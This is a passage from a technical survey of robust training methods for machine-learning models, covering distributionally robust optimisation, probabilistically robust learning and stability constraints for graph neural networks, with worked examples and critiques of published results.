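The adversary can choose any subgroup that makes up at least a fifth of the data, because keeping only that subgroup multiplies its members' weights by at most five. No such subgroup can have an average loss above 2.0, whether it consists of older patients, night-time photographs or a category nobody has thought of. This protects a developer who suspects hidden weak spots but cannot name them.

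The protection largely disappears with the 0-or-1 loss. If a classifier errs on 4% of examples, its worst fifth contains all of these errors, so the CVaR is 4/20, or 20%. In general, the CVaR equals the error rate divided by β, up to a maximum of 1. Among classifiers with error rates below β, minimising CVaR therefore selects the same classifier as ERM. Reweighting can change the choice only if the loss distinguishes bad predictions from very bad ones, as cross-entropy does.

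Reweighting neighbourhoods can also use other measures of distance, such as total variation, which lets the adversary move a fixed share of the total weight to any examples in the sample. Moving 20% of the weight in the example from losses of 0.1 to the loss of 3.0 raises the mean from 0.48 to 1.06. Kuhn and colleagues give the general formula for this worst-case mean, which is a weighted average of the largest loss and a CVaR. Here it gives 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.575 = 1.06, where 0.575 is the average of the worst eight losses. If the adversary may also put weight on examples outside the sample, the largest possible loss replaces 3.0.

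The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, under the new weights, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old weights. Within a fixed divergence, the weights that maximise the mean loss grow exponentially with the loss. In the example, a radius of about 0.87 gives a worst-case mean of 2.02, almost the same as CVaR, but puts 63% of the weight on the worst data point. A model can therefore have nearly the same risk under two neighbourhoods, even though training would weight the data differently under each.

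This emphasis on extreme losses is a defect when the extremes are mistakes. If the loss of 3.0 comes from a wrongly labelled record, CVaR gives that record half of the total weight. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue that developers should treat corrupted training records and later shifts as separate problems, because a corrupted record deserves less weight and a neglected group deserves more. Their efficient algorithm handles both at once, with an error that grows as the square root of the corrupted fraction. It covers models built on a linear score and uses a transport neighbourhood instead of a reweighting one.

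### Transport neighbourhoods

Reweighting the training distribution cannot produce inputs outside it. Birrell and Shen (2026) point out in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* that it therefore cannot model adversarial attacks, which create new inputs. A transport neighbourhood instead limits how far an adversary can move the data on average. For example, moving 10% of the examples by a distance of 2 and leaving the rest in place gives an average movement of 0.2. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into another, and the neighbourhood of radius ε contains every distribution within a distance ε of the training distribution.

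The adversary's problem ranges over infinitely many distributions, but its dual has a single unknown λ. For a radius ε above 0 and a transport cost c, the largest expected loss is

minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E[ maximum over x′ of ( ℓ(h(x′), y) − λ · c(x, x′) ) ] }

Kuhn and colleagues prove this equality for upper semicontinuous losses, provided that the expected loss on the original distribution is not minus infinity. Upper semicontinuity means that the loss at a point is never lower than the values it approaches nearby. The formula as written keeps labels fixed. λ can be read as a penalty per unit of movement. Each example moves to the point where the increase in loss minus the penalty is largest, and minimising over λ finds the penalty at which the total movement fits the budget. For training, the inner maximisation is again a search for a harmful input, but with a penalty on distance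 instead of a hard limit.

For models with a linear score w·x, the whole calculation reduces to a penalty. Suppose the loss is convex in the score and has a steepest slope of 1, as with the logistic loss used in classification or the absolute error used in regression. Moving an input by a distance t changes the score by at most t times a norm of w, so it raises the loss by at most that amount. If the average movement is at most ε, the average loss rises by at most ε times the norm. When inputs may lie anywhere in space, an adversary can come as close to this limit as desired, which gives

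worst-case expected loss = ordinary expected loss + ε‖w‖*

If the inputs are limited to a range, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is still an upper bound. The star marks the dual norm, which depends on how one measures movement. For Euclidean distance, ‖w‖* is the Euclidean length of w. If one instead measures the largest change to any single pixel value, ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights. The classifier with 3,072 equal weights and Euclidean length 1 has a dual norm of 1 for Euclidean distance and about 55 for the largest change, which is why a shift of 0.01 in every colour value harmed it so much.

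Many developers already penalise the size of the weights to prevent overfitting, and the equation shows exactly how much robustness a given penalty provides. Unlike the penalty from training on small noise, the transport penalty is proportional to ‖w‖* rather than to a squared length, and it does not shrink as the number of pixels grows.

The distributions behind the equation can concentrate the movement in a few examples. Since only the average movement is limited, the adversary may leave 99% of the examples alone and move the remaining 1% a hundred times as far as the radius. Kuhn and colleagues use this strategy in their proof, moving ever fewer examples ever further. Li and colleagues note that if the loss grows faster than linearly, the worst case is infinite for every model and every positive radius. With a squared loss, for example, moving a share q of the data by a distance ε/q adds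 about q · (ε/q)² = ε²/q, an amount that grows without limit as q shrinks.

The Wasserstein distance of order 2 penalises large moves more heavily than order 1 does because it uses squared distance. According to the survey's formulas, the worst-case CVaR of a linear loss at level β exceeds the ordinary CVaR by ε‖w‖*/β for order 1 and by ε‖w‖*/√β for order 2. For the worst fifth of losses (β = 0.2), this is 5 and about 2.2 times ε‖w‖*. The increase is smaller for order 2 because the adversary gains by moving only the examples that already have the highest losses, and the squared penalty reduces how far it can move them.

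### Worst-case input risk as distributional robustness

In the limit of infinite order, the Wasserstein distance depends only on the greatest distance that any probability mass moves. The Wasserstein neighbourhood of order infinity with radius ε therefore contains every distribution that an adversary can reach by moving each input by at most ε. DRO over this neighbourhood is the same problem as minimising worst-case input risk.

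An adversary who moves each input by at most ε cannot raise the loss on any example above the highest loss within distance ε, so the expected loss is at most the worst-case input risk. If the adversary moves every input to the point within distance ε where the loss is highest, the resulting distribution is in the neighbourhood and its expected loss equals this bound.

Kuhn and colleagues prove the result for inputs in a compact domain, such as images with pixel values from 0 to 1. They also assume that the loss is upper semicontinuous and that its expected value on the original distribution is not minus infinity. Compactness and upper semicontinuity ensure that a most harmful point exists. The 0-or-1 loss is upper semicontinuous if a tie on the decision boundary counts as an error. The labels must also stay fixed. Birrell and Shen ensure this by making the transport cost infinite for any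 change of label, as they do for any movement beyond the limit.

The equivalence also shows that this set of distributions is narrow. An adversary who can only perturb inputs cannot change the proportions of the labels, for example by making a disease more common, or turn daytime scenes into night-time ones if that requires changes of more than ε per pixel. A reweighting adversary cannot add new photographs. A model could therefore be perfectly robust to one of these kinds of change and still fail under the other.

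Some neighbourhoods combine the two. The Lévy–Prokhorov neighbourhood of radius ε lets a share ε of the examples go anywhere, while the rest may move by at most ε. Under the same conditions, the largest expected loss is

ε × (largest possible loss) + (1−ε) × (CVaR at level 1−ε of the worst loss near each input)

Birrell and Shen study a more flexible combination, in which the adversary first reweights the data and then moves it, with a penalty for each step. They report earlier experiments in which adding the reweighting step to adversarial training improved robustness, because training then concentrated on the most troublesome perturbed examples. In other experiments, it helped to soften the limit on perturbations, so that the search could leave the allowed set if an especially harmful input lay just outside.

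### Group DRO

A developer often knows which groups are at risk, such as hospitals, regions or age bands. Group DRO minimises the expected loss in the worst of them:

minimise over h: maximum over groups g of E[ℓ(h(x), y) | group g]

This is DRO over all mixtures of the groups. A mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the groups' expected losses, so no mixture can have a higher expected loss than the worst group. Kuhn and colleagues discuss sets of mixtures built from any family of distributions, which they call mixture ambiguity sets.

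Group DRO keeps a weight for each group during training. After each batch, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with that group's current loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model on the weighted loss. Groups with high loss therefore count for more until their loss falls. Unlike importance weighting, group DRO doesn't require the developer to know the future mix of groups in advance, only to specify the groups.

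Consider again the model that errs on 2% of younger and 20% of older patients, and a second model with errors of 5% and 8%:

| Model | Younger patients | Older patients | 90/10 mix | 50/50 mix | Worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 11% | 20% |
| B | 5% | 8% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 8% |

ERM on the 90/10 training mix selects model A, as does minimising the CVaR of the 0-or-1 loss at the 10% level (38% for A against 53% for B). Group DRO selects model B. CVaR does cover the older patients, because they are a tenth of the data, but its adversary can do more harm by choosing a tenth that includes errors from both age groups. Knowing the groups therefore gives a less pessimistic bound and, in this case, a different choice of model.

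Because group DRO relies on the groups the developer lists, it does not protect against poor performance on an unlisted group or a change within a group. A group with unpredictable answers can also dominate the objective. If 15% of diagnoses among older patients are unpredictable from their records, no model can have an error below 15% for that group, and reducing the error among younger patients below 15% does not improve the objective. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would remove the problem, but nobody knows those losses exactly.

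### What a finite sample can guarantee

All of these methods replace the true distribution P with a sample. The largest loss over a neighbourhood of the sample is informative about the neighbourhood of P only if the sample is close to P. The analysis depends on what the radius is for. If it guards only against sampling error, it should shrink as the data grow, since a larger sample lies closer to P. For one reweighting neighbourhood, based on how likely the observed data would be under each candidate distribution, Kuhn and colleagues report that a radius proportional to 1/n gives the tightest confidence bound on the expected loss in large samples. If the radius represents an attacker's power, it must stay fixed, because attackers do not weaken as the training set grows.

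Birrell and Shen prove a guarantee for a fixed radius. Let B be an upper bound on the loss, and compare the best achievable worst-case value on the sample with the best achievable value on P. The chance that the first exceeds the second by 2Dₙ + t or more is at most

exp(−2nt²/B²)

and the same limit applies to the chance that it falls short by that much. Dₙ measures how complex the set of candidate models is and, under suitable assumptions, goes to zero as n grows. With losses between 0 and 1 and 10,000 examples, t is about 0.015 at 99% confidence. The remaining term, 2Dₙ, can be much larger for a neural network.

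Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only Wasserstein distances. Birrell and Shen extend them to the softened limits that developers use in adversarial training and, for classification, to limits that combine reweighting with movement. They also prove that a model that solves the problem on the sample nearly solves it on P. Their analysis of softened limits assumes that the loss cannot change arbitrarily fast as the input moves, which excludes the 0-or-1 loss. The inequality also compares exact optimal values, whereas adversarial training on a deep network finds neither the exact worst inputs nor the exact best model. It therefore accounts for the uncertainty from using a finite sample, but not for the uncertainty from an inexact search.

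Kim and Kwon study how the best achievable worst-case risk varies from one sample to another. They work in an idealised setting where the developer may choose any classifier, the loss is one minus the probability the classifier gives the right label, and the attacker cannot change how common each class is. They prove two central limit theorems, which state that an estimate's random error approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. The first centres the estimate on its expected value, while the second uses a smoothed version of the risk and centres its estimate on the corresponding value for P.

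The choice of centre matters greatly in practice. Suppose training examples from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, as is common with high-dimensional data. A classifier free to take any shape can then give the right label throughout the ε-neighbourhood of every example, so its worst-case risk on the sample is zero, even though the risk on P may be far from zero. Repeating the experiment with fresh samples would give zero almost every time, so a narrow interval around the expected value would be correct but almost useless for estimating the true risk.

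The theorem for the smoothed risk is relevant for that purpose, although it describes the smoothed problem instead of the original. Both theorems also require the attacker's dual problem to have an essentially unique solution. Kim and Kwon prove this for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, meaning that the inputs of each class do not fall into separate regions. For a trained network with a restricted form and an approximate search, a confidence interval for the true worst-case risk still requires fresh test data and a verified bound on each example.

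## Guarding against most perturbations instead of all

A worst-case guarantee covers every change in the perturbation set, including changes that almost never occur by chance. If a few rare changes cause most of the accuracy loss in worst-case training, a developer could ignore them and still protect the model against nearly every change that noise produces. For this reason, Robey and colleagues introduce a tolerance ρ, where a value of 0.01 permits failure on one change in a hundred.

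Guarding against most cases instead of all has worked in other fields. Since the 1950s, planners have used chance constraints, which require a plan to succeed with high probability instead of always. In computer science, smoothed analysis explains why the simplex algorithm for linear programming usually runs fast, although contrived inputs can make it very slow. Robey and colleagues also cite research suggesting that harmful changes to images lie mostly in regions of very small volume.

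Their strongest theoretical support comes from a simple model with two classes. The inputs of each class scatter around a centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin. The changes are uniform over a ball of radius ε. An input needs a margin of ε to withstand all of them, but only about zε/√d to withstand a share 1−ρ, where d is the dimension and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ. If ρ = 0.01 (so z is 2.33), d = 3,072 and ε = 1, the required margin falls from 1 to about 0.042.

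Suppose that each centre is at a distance of 2 from the origin and that 90% of examples belong to one class. The best linear classifier for each goal then has these error rates:

| Goal for each input | Clean error | Inputs that miss the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Right without any change | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Right on 99% of changes | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Right on all changes | 1.9% | 7.0% |

Robey and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance ρ above zero, the lowest achievable risk approaches the lowest clean risk as the dimension d grows, with a difference of order 1/√d. For ρ = 0, the difference does not vanish. They also show that some learning problems need far less data with a small tolerance than in the worst case.

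In the same calculation, however, the classifier with the lowest clean error also misses the 99% goal on only 1.3% of inputs, so training for that goal gains almost nothing here. The goal is easy to meet because it requires little beyond ordinary accuracy. Neural networks have less regular decision boundaries, which leaves more room for improvement.

### Three risks between the average and the worst case

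Several risks lie between the average and the worst case. In the formulas below, ℓ is the loss on one input after a random perturbation, and E and P are the expectation and probability over the perturbation distribution. Each formula gives the risk for a single input, which training averages over the examples.

| Risk | Formula | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| q-norm | (E[ℓ^q])^(1/q) | q = 1 gives the average; a large q approaches the largest loss |
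| Tilted average | (1/t) · ln E[e^(tℓ)] | t near 0 gives the average; a large t approaches the largest loss |
| Quantile | smallest u with P[ℓ > u] ≤ ρ | ρ = 0 gives the largest loss; ρ = 0.05 ignores the worst 5% |

"Largest" here excludes losses that occur with probability zero. An attacker could still choose a perturbation that causes such a loss, so even at ρ = 0 the quantile can be lower than the true worst case.

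Take one input with 100 equally likely changes, and suppose that the model misclassifies exactly one of them. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risks are:

| Risk | Value |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.01 |
| q-norm, q = 2 | 0.10 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 0.63 |
| Tilted average, t = 1 | 0.017 |
| Tilted average, t = 10 | 0.54 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.05 | 0 (a pass) |
| Worst case | 1 |

Rice, Bair and colleagues proposed the q-norm for this purpose in 2021. According to Robey and colleagues, it is too hard to evaluate efficiently during training. When q is large, a few rare losses dominate the expectation, and ordinary sampling usually misses them. It is also unclear what a given q protects against. If a model has a cross-entropy loss of 10 on one perturbation in 100 and no loss on the rest, its norm for q = 10 is 6.3. A model that misclassifies every perturbed input, with a loss of 6.3 each time, has the same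 norm.

The tilted average, which Li, Beirami and colleagues developed from 2020, is similarly hard to interpret. Its gradients also become unstable in deep networks when t is large. The gradient weights each perturbation by e^(tℓ), where ℓ is its loss, so with t = 10 a perturbation whose loss is higher by 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight, and a single sampled perturbation can determine the whole update.

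The quantile avoids the problem of interpretation because ρ is the share of changes on which failure does not count. With the 0-or-1 loss, the quantile risk is the share of inputs on which the model fails for more than ρ of the changes. The quantile has long been used in finance, where it is called value-at-risk.

The 2022 paper makes two incorrect statements about the quantile. It identifies the quantile with the inverse distribution function at ρ, but the level should be 1−ρ. With 100 losses and ρ = 0.05, the inverse at 0.05 is the fifth-smallest loss, whereas the definition requires the 95th-smallest. The paper also equates the quantile at ρ = 1/2 with the average whenever the perturbation distribution is symmetric, but this follows only if the losses themselves are symmetric. In the example with one error in 100 changes, the median loss is 0 and the average is 0.01, even if the changes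 are symmetric around the input.

### Why training uses CVaR in place of the quantile

The quantile is hard to minimise because it can stay constant while the model improves. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and three equally likely perturbations give the losses max(w, 0), max(−w, 0) and 1. With ρ = 1/3, the largest loss is excluded and the quantile is the second largest, which equals min(|w|, 1). At w = 2 the losses are 2, 0 and 1, so the quantile is 1. Reducing w to 1.9 lowers the first loss but leaves the quantile at 1. The gradient of the quantile is therefore zero, and gradient descent would not move w towards 0, where the quantile is 0.

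Robey and colleagues therefore minimise CVaR at level ρ, the average of the worst fraction ρ of losses. This average cannot be lower than the smallest loss in that fraction, so CVaR is an upper bound on the quantile. It is also convex in the losses, and Nemirovski and Shapiro showed in 2007 that no convex upper bound is tighter. In the example with three changes, CVaR is the largest loss, which is the larger of |w| and 1. At w = 2, CVaR falls as w decreases, so its gradient moves training towards smaller weights.

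Even the tightest convex bound can lead to the wrong model. In this example, CVaR equals 1 everywhere between w = −1 and w = 1. Training may stop at w = 1, where the quantile is still 1, because CVaR is no lower at w = 0.

With the 0-or-1 loss, the input misclassified under one in 100 perturbations passes at ρ = 0.05 but has a CVaR of 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, so training would still penalize that error. For inputs that pass, CVaR is the average error under perturbation divided by ρ. A large ρ therefore makes the method behave much like noise augmentation.

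### The training algorithm

The algorithm uses the variational formula for CVaR. For each example it minimises

α + (1/ρ) · average over δ of max(ℓ(h(x+δ), y) − α, 0)

over both the threshold α and the model's weights. One update works as follows:

1. Take a batch of B examples, each with its own threshold α.
2. For each example, draw M random changes from the perturbation distribution and compute the loss on each.
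3. Count the losses that are at least α, and compute g = 1 − count/(ρM). This estimates the slope of the objective with respect to α.
4. Replace α with α − η·g, where η is a step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a total of T times, with fresh changes each time.
6. Hold each α fixed. For every sampled loss above α, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. Add up these gradients and divide by ρMB.
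7. Move the weights a small step against this gradient, and go on to the next batch.

Steps 2 to 5 find the quantile. With M = 20 and ρ = 0.1, two losses out of 20 should reach the threshold. If five do, g is 1 − 5/2 = −1.5 and the threshold rises. If none do, g is 1 and the threshold falls. Step 6 then uses only the losses above the threshold, which are roughly the worst fraction ρ. The algorithm can learn only from the harmful changes that random sampling draws, because, unlike adversarial training, it never searches for a harmful direction.

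This becomes a problem when ρ is small. Robey and colleagues used M = 20, and 20 random changes have only an 18% chance of including any of the worst 1%. With ρ = 0.01, g is 1 when no loss reaches the threshold and −4 when one does, so the threshold fluctuates. More samples would help, but the sampling already takes a lot of computation. With M = 20 and T = 5, the steps above evaluate the loss 100 times per example before the update, while ten-step adversarial training computes about eleven gradients. The random evaluations can run in parallel, unlike the search steps in adversarial training, but the paper's claim that its method takes considerably less computation does not follow from the algorithm as written.

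### The 2022 results and a later rerun

Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each colour value could change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, with all such changes equally likely. They drew 100 changes per test image to measure how many images the network got right at least 99% of the time:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Images right on 99% of changes | Accuracy under attack |
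|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Noise augmentation | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Tilted average | 93.19% | 76.46% | 8.93% |
| q-norm | 85.07% | 74.76% | 3.24% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| DALE, a variant of adversarial training | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Probabilistically robust learning kept almost all of the clean accuracy and did best on the measure it was designed for. It led DALE by 5.65 percentage points, although the paper's text gives the lead as more than six. Much of that lead comes from higher clean accuracy. DALE lost 1.93 points between the first and second columns, while the new method lost 5.27. Adversarially trained networks were therefore more consistent under random changes but less accurate on clean inputs.

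The advantage was smaller on other data. On photographs of house numbers, the new method led noise augmentation by 1.8 points at the same tolerance. On handwritten digits, it led adversarial training by 0.2 points, but its accuracy under attack was 26%, compared with 94% for adversarial training, so a developer would have little reason to prefer it there.

The test is also fairly noisy. An image on which the network truly fails 2% of the time should not pass at ρ = 0.01, but it has a 40% chance of producing at most one error in 100 draws.

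A more serious doubt is how to interpret ρ. Robey and colleagues used cross-validation to choose its training value from eight values between 0.01 and 4, and found that larger values tended to give better results, even on the strict 99% measure. But ρ is supposed to be a share of changes, which cannot exceed 1. In the algorithm, a ρ above 1 makes g always positive, so the threshold keeps falling. Once the threshold is below all the losses, step 6 averages the gradient over all the sampled changes, as noise augmentation does. If cross-validation selected such a value, the result would be little evidence about the benefit of targeting the quantile.

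Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, reran the method on CIFAR-10 with fixed training values of ρ and averaged each result over three runs:

| Training value of ρ | Clean accuracy | Images right on 99% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.73% | 69.96% |
| 0.1 | 88.28% | 78.28% |
| 0.3 | 89.97% | 80.87% |
| 0.5 | 90.74% | 81.57% |

Training with ρ = 0.01, a tolerance of 1%, gave the worst result at that tolerance. Even the best result, 81.57%, was 7 points below the 2022 figure and slightly below what Robey and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. Accuracy under attack also did not rise steadily as ρ fell. It was 7.20% at ρ = 0.3 and 0.24% at ρ = 0.01. Bungert and colleagues selected models by clean validation accuracy and did not rerun the baselines, so comparisons with the 2022 table are approximate. Still, a user who sets ρ to the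 tolerance they want cannot expect this algorithm to achieve it.

### The size of the decision boundary

Bungert and colleagues also found a fault in the quantile risk. Suppose a classifier gets an image wrong but gets 99% of its noisy copies right. At ρ = 0.01, the quantile risk counts no error for that image. A classifier could therefore assign the wrong label throughout a tiny region around every training example and still have a risk of zero.

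Their remedy is to take the larger of the clean loss and the quantile loss for each input. With the 0-or-1 loss, this gives

modified risk = clean risk + share of examples that are right when unperturbed but fail on more than ρ of the changes

The second term involves only inputs near the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label switches, because no allowed change can move other inputs across it. When ε is small, these inputs form a thin strip along the boundary. The share of examples in the strip depends on its width, the size of the boundary and the density of the data there. Minimising the modified risk therefore penalises long, winding boundaries, especially where they run through dense data. Bungert and colleagues prove this for smooth boundaries in the limit of small ε.

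Worst-case risk also equals the clean risk plus a penalty, which is the share of correctly classified examples that some allowed change pushes across the boundary. Its strip around the boundary therefore has the full width ε on each side. Guarding against 99% of changes drawn uniformly from a ball in 3,072 dimensions reduces this width to 0.042ε. The penalty on the boundary is then about 4% as strong as in worst-case training, which is consistent with the small loss of clean accuracy and the lack of protection against attacks.

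At ρ = 1/2 or above, the penalty vanishes in this limit because a nearly flat boundary never puts more than half of a correctly classified input's neighbourhood on the wrong side. CVaR avoids this because it assigns a loss of t/ρ when a share t of the perturbations fails, even if t does not exceed ρ.

The shape of this charge also matters for whether a best classifier exists. Bungert and colleagues prove that one does when the charge never decreases and is concave, meaning that each additional failure adds no more than the one before. The CVaR charge meets both conditions. The pass-or-fail charge is not concave because it jumps from 0 to 1 at ρ, and they have no existence proof for it when classifiers must assign each point a single label.

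Two examples of different classes whose neighbourhoods overlap show why it is difficult to prove that a best classifier exists. Suppose that each example can tolerate errors on up to 90% of the overlap. A classifier can then divide the overlap into alternating stripes of the two labels, about half each, and both examples pass. The standard proof takes a sequence of ever better classifiers and shows that it approaches a best one. Here, finer stripes work equally well, but they approach a uniform mixture that assigns neither label and so is not a classifier. Replacing the mixture with a single label across the overlap would make the other example fail.

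For soft classifiers, which may output any value between 0 and 1, Bungert and colleagues prove that a solution exists even with the pass-or-fail penalty. The result covers neural networks with continuous activation functions and bounded weights, so it applies to many models that people train in practice.

Their analysis also contradicts the claim that the original method moves smoothly between ordinary and worst-case training. As ρ goes to infinity, the original CVaR objective tends to zero for every classifier, whereas the modified one tends to the clean risk. As ρ goes to zero, the lowest achievable risks of both versions approach the lowest worst-case risk, under mild conditions on the perturbation distribution, but the classifiers that achieve them may still be far from robust. In one example, a classifier that is optimal in this limit has a risk of 20% but mislabels a single point that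 random perturbations hit with probability zero. An attacker can move another 40% of the data onto that point, raising the worst-case risk to 60%.

The modification has made little difference in practice. Bungert and colleagues took images that a trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified and tested 100 noisy copies of each. For the vast majority of these images, the network also misclassified all 100 copies, but for some it classified most copies correctly. They found no strong evidence that the modified method produced fewer such images, which they attribute to the rough estimate of CVaR from a small sample. Accuracy on clean images rose or fell by about a percentage point or less.

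### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) returns to searching for harmful changes but gives the most extreme ones less weight. Its goal is to raise the probability that a model stays correct after a random change, and it uses no tolerance ρ. For a single input, this probability is one minus the average perturbed error.

They describe adversarial examples as draws from the overlap of two distributions. The first is concentrated near the original input. The second puts more probability where the loss is higher, in proportion to e^(cℓ) for some constant c. If training pushes the two apart, harmful examples close to the input should become rarer. Zhang and colleagues measure the separation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and derive from it a lower bound on the survival rate. Written out, the divergence cancels against the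 other terms and leaves

survival rate ≥ 1 − (average loss under random changes) / (smallest loss at which the model errs)

By Markov's inequality, if every error has a loss of at least m, the error rate is at most the average loss divided by m. With cross-entropy, a wrong prediction means the correct label had a probability of at most one half, so m is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees a survival rate of at least about 90%. Maximising this lower bound on the survival rate means minimising the average loss on perturbed inputs, which is also the objective of noise augmentation.

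The method differs in how it estimates that average. For each image, it runs a noisy gradient search that raises the loss while staying near the original. This search oversamples high-loss examples by a factor of e^(cℓ), so the method weights each example in proportion to e^(−cℓ) to compensate. As the number of examples per image grows, the weighted gradient converges to the gradient of the average perturbed loss.

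To save computation, Zhang and colleagues draw only one example per image and compare the weights across a batch of images. The original weights would then concentrate almost entirely on the easiest images, so they replace c with a small constant β, such as 0.001. At that value, an example whose loss is 10 higher gets only 1% less weight. The practical method is then nearly the same as adversarial training with a noisier search, and the convergence result no longer applies to it.

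On CIFAR-10 with a standard 18-layer network, they report:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Survival rate at noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 16.36% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 82.00% | 45.80% | 77.03% |
| Probabilistic Adversarial Training | 82.44% | 32.53% | 80.62% |

The survival rates probably cover only images the network classifies correctly without noise, because the new method's rate at a noise scale of 0.1 is 95.53%, far above its clean accuracy. Compared with adversarial training, the method gained 3.6 points of survival but lost 13 points of accuracy under attack. It also had the highest survival rates of the methods compared on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

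The benefit of the weights is less certain. Removing them lowered the survival rate of a wider network on CIFAR-100 from 67.12% to 63.98% at the largest noise scale, but made no difference for the 18-layer network on the same data. Adding them to ordinary adversarial training raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. If β was close to 0.001, a three-point effect from such small changes in weight would be surprising. The reported results include no measure of variation between runs.

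Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with the 2022 method, so we can't tell from their results which protects better against random changes. The new method's clean accuracy is 11 points below that of ordinary training, although the main reason to tolerate rare failures was to recover that accuracy.

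## Capping the gap between clean and perturbed loss

The methods described so far include robustness in the training objective, where it is traded off against clean accuracy. Capping the robustness gap instead leaves clean risk as the objective. A film service, for example, wants the most accurate recommendations from its current data, and may accept slightly larger errors when the similarities between films change.

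A cap on this gap is easy to state because it is in the same units as the loss. If ordinary training already meets the cap, adding it doesn't reduce accuracy. The developer also doesn't need to know in advance how hard the task is. Some ratings can't be predicted from a user's other ratings, so a limit on the perturbed loss itself might be unachievable. That unpredictability raises the clean and perturbed losses by similar amounts, so it has little effect on the gap.

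### How a graph neural network responds to a changed graph

Cerviño and colleagues apply the idea to graph neural networks. The input x is a list with one number for each node. In the film example, each node is a film and each number is one user's rating, or 0 if there is none. Multiplying x by the matrix of link strengths, S, gives each film the sum of its neighbours' values, weighted by the strength of the links. Multiplying by S again brings in values from two links away. A graph filter combines these results,

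h₀x + h₁Sx + h₂S²x + …

and training learns the coefficients h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. A layer applies several filters and then a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input to the next.

Suppose two films have a link of strength 0.5, and a user has given the first film a 4 and not rated the second. The filter 2Sx predicts 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4 for the second film. If the link strengthens to 0.6, the prediction rises by 20% to 4.8. A second layer with the same filter passes the value back to the first film, giving 4 on the original graph and 5.76 on the changed one, a 44% increase. Adding layers can therefore amplify the effect of a change to the graph.

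A network is stable with constant C if changing the graph by at most ε changes the output by at most Cε times the length of the input. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro, 2019) studies when this holds using the eigenvectors of S, which are patterns of values that multiplication by S only rescales, by a factor μ called the eigenvalue. A filter multiplies each pattern by h(μ) = h₀ + h₁μ + h₂μ² + …. If every link grows by a fraction ε, each eigenvalue moves from μ to (1+ε)μ, and the multiplier changes by about εμh′(μ), where h′ is the slope of h. This change stays small only if the multiplier is nearly constant at large eigenvalues.

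A filter that treats all large eigenvalues alike can't distinguish the patterns that belong to them. Gama and colleagues show that a linear filter therefore can't be both stable and able to tell these patterns apart. A graph neural network can be both, because its nonlinear function moves some of the information in these patterns to small eigenvalues, where a stable filter can still use it.

The resulting guarantees can be very loose. *Graph Neural Networks* (2020) bounds the change in a single filter's output in proportion to ε. *Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals* (2026) restates the bound for a network with D layers and F features per layer, where the constant is

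A(1 + δ√N) · D · (BF)^(D−1)

Here N is the number of nodes, A limits how fast the filters' multipliers change, B limits their size, and δ, which is at most 8, measures how misaligned the eigenvectors of the perturbation are with those of the graph. For 1,682 films, two layers and 64 features, with A = B = 1, the constant is 128 if δ = 0 and about 42,000 if δ = 8. Both are too large to be useful limits on errors in ratings from 1 to 5. The theory shows that some constant exists, but a developer who needs a small one has to obtain it through training.

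### The constraint and the training algorithm

Cerviño and colleagues solve this problem:

minimise the clean risk, subject to E[perturbed loss − clean loss] ≤ Cε

The expectation is over inputs, correct answers and randomly changed graphs. To handle the constraint, they introduce a dual variable λ, which is never negative, and add λ times the violation to the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

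clean + λ · (perturbed − clean − Cε) = (1−λ) · clean + λ · perturbed − λCε

For a fixed λ, the last term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect training. The rest is the clean risk when λ = 0 and the average perturbed risk, as in noise augmentation, when λ = 1. Between these values, training minimises a weighted average of the two. The method is therefore equivalent to mixing perturbed graphs into the training data and adjusting their share automatically, whereas a fixed penalty would keep λ constant.

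Training starts with λ = 0 and alternates between the model and λ:

1. Take a batch of users and draw several randomly changed graphs.
2. Compute the average loss on the original graph and the average loss over all pairs of a user and a changed graph.
3. Move the filter coefficients a small step in the direction that lowers (1−λ) · clean + λ · perturbed.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for the remaining batches, which completes one epoch.
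5. Draw new samples of users and changed graphs, and estimate the gap again.
6. Add η · (gap − Cε) to λ, where η is a step size. If the result is negative, set λ to 0. Then start the next epoch.

Suppose the clean loss is 0.30, the perturbed loss is 0.42 and the cap is 0.05. The gap of 0.12 exceeds the cap by 0.07. With η = 0.05, λ rises by 0.0035, for example from 0.2 to 0.2035, and the perturbed graphs get slightly more weight in the next epoch. If the perturbed loss later falls to 0.33 while the clean loss stays at 0.30, the gap is 0.02 below the cap and λ falls by 0.001.

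### The MovieLens experiment

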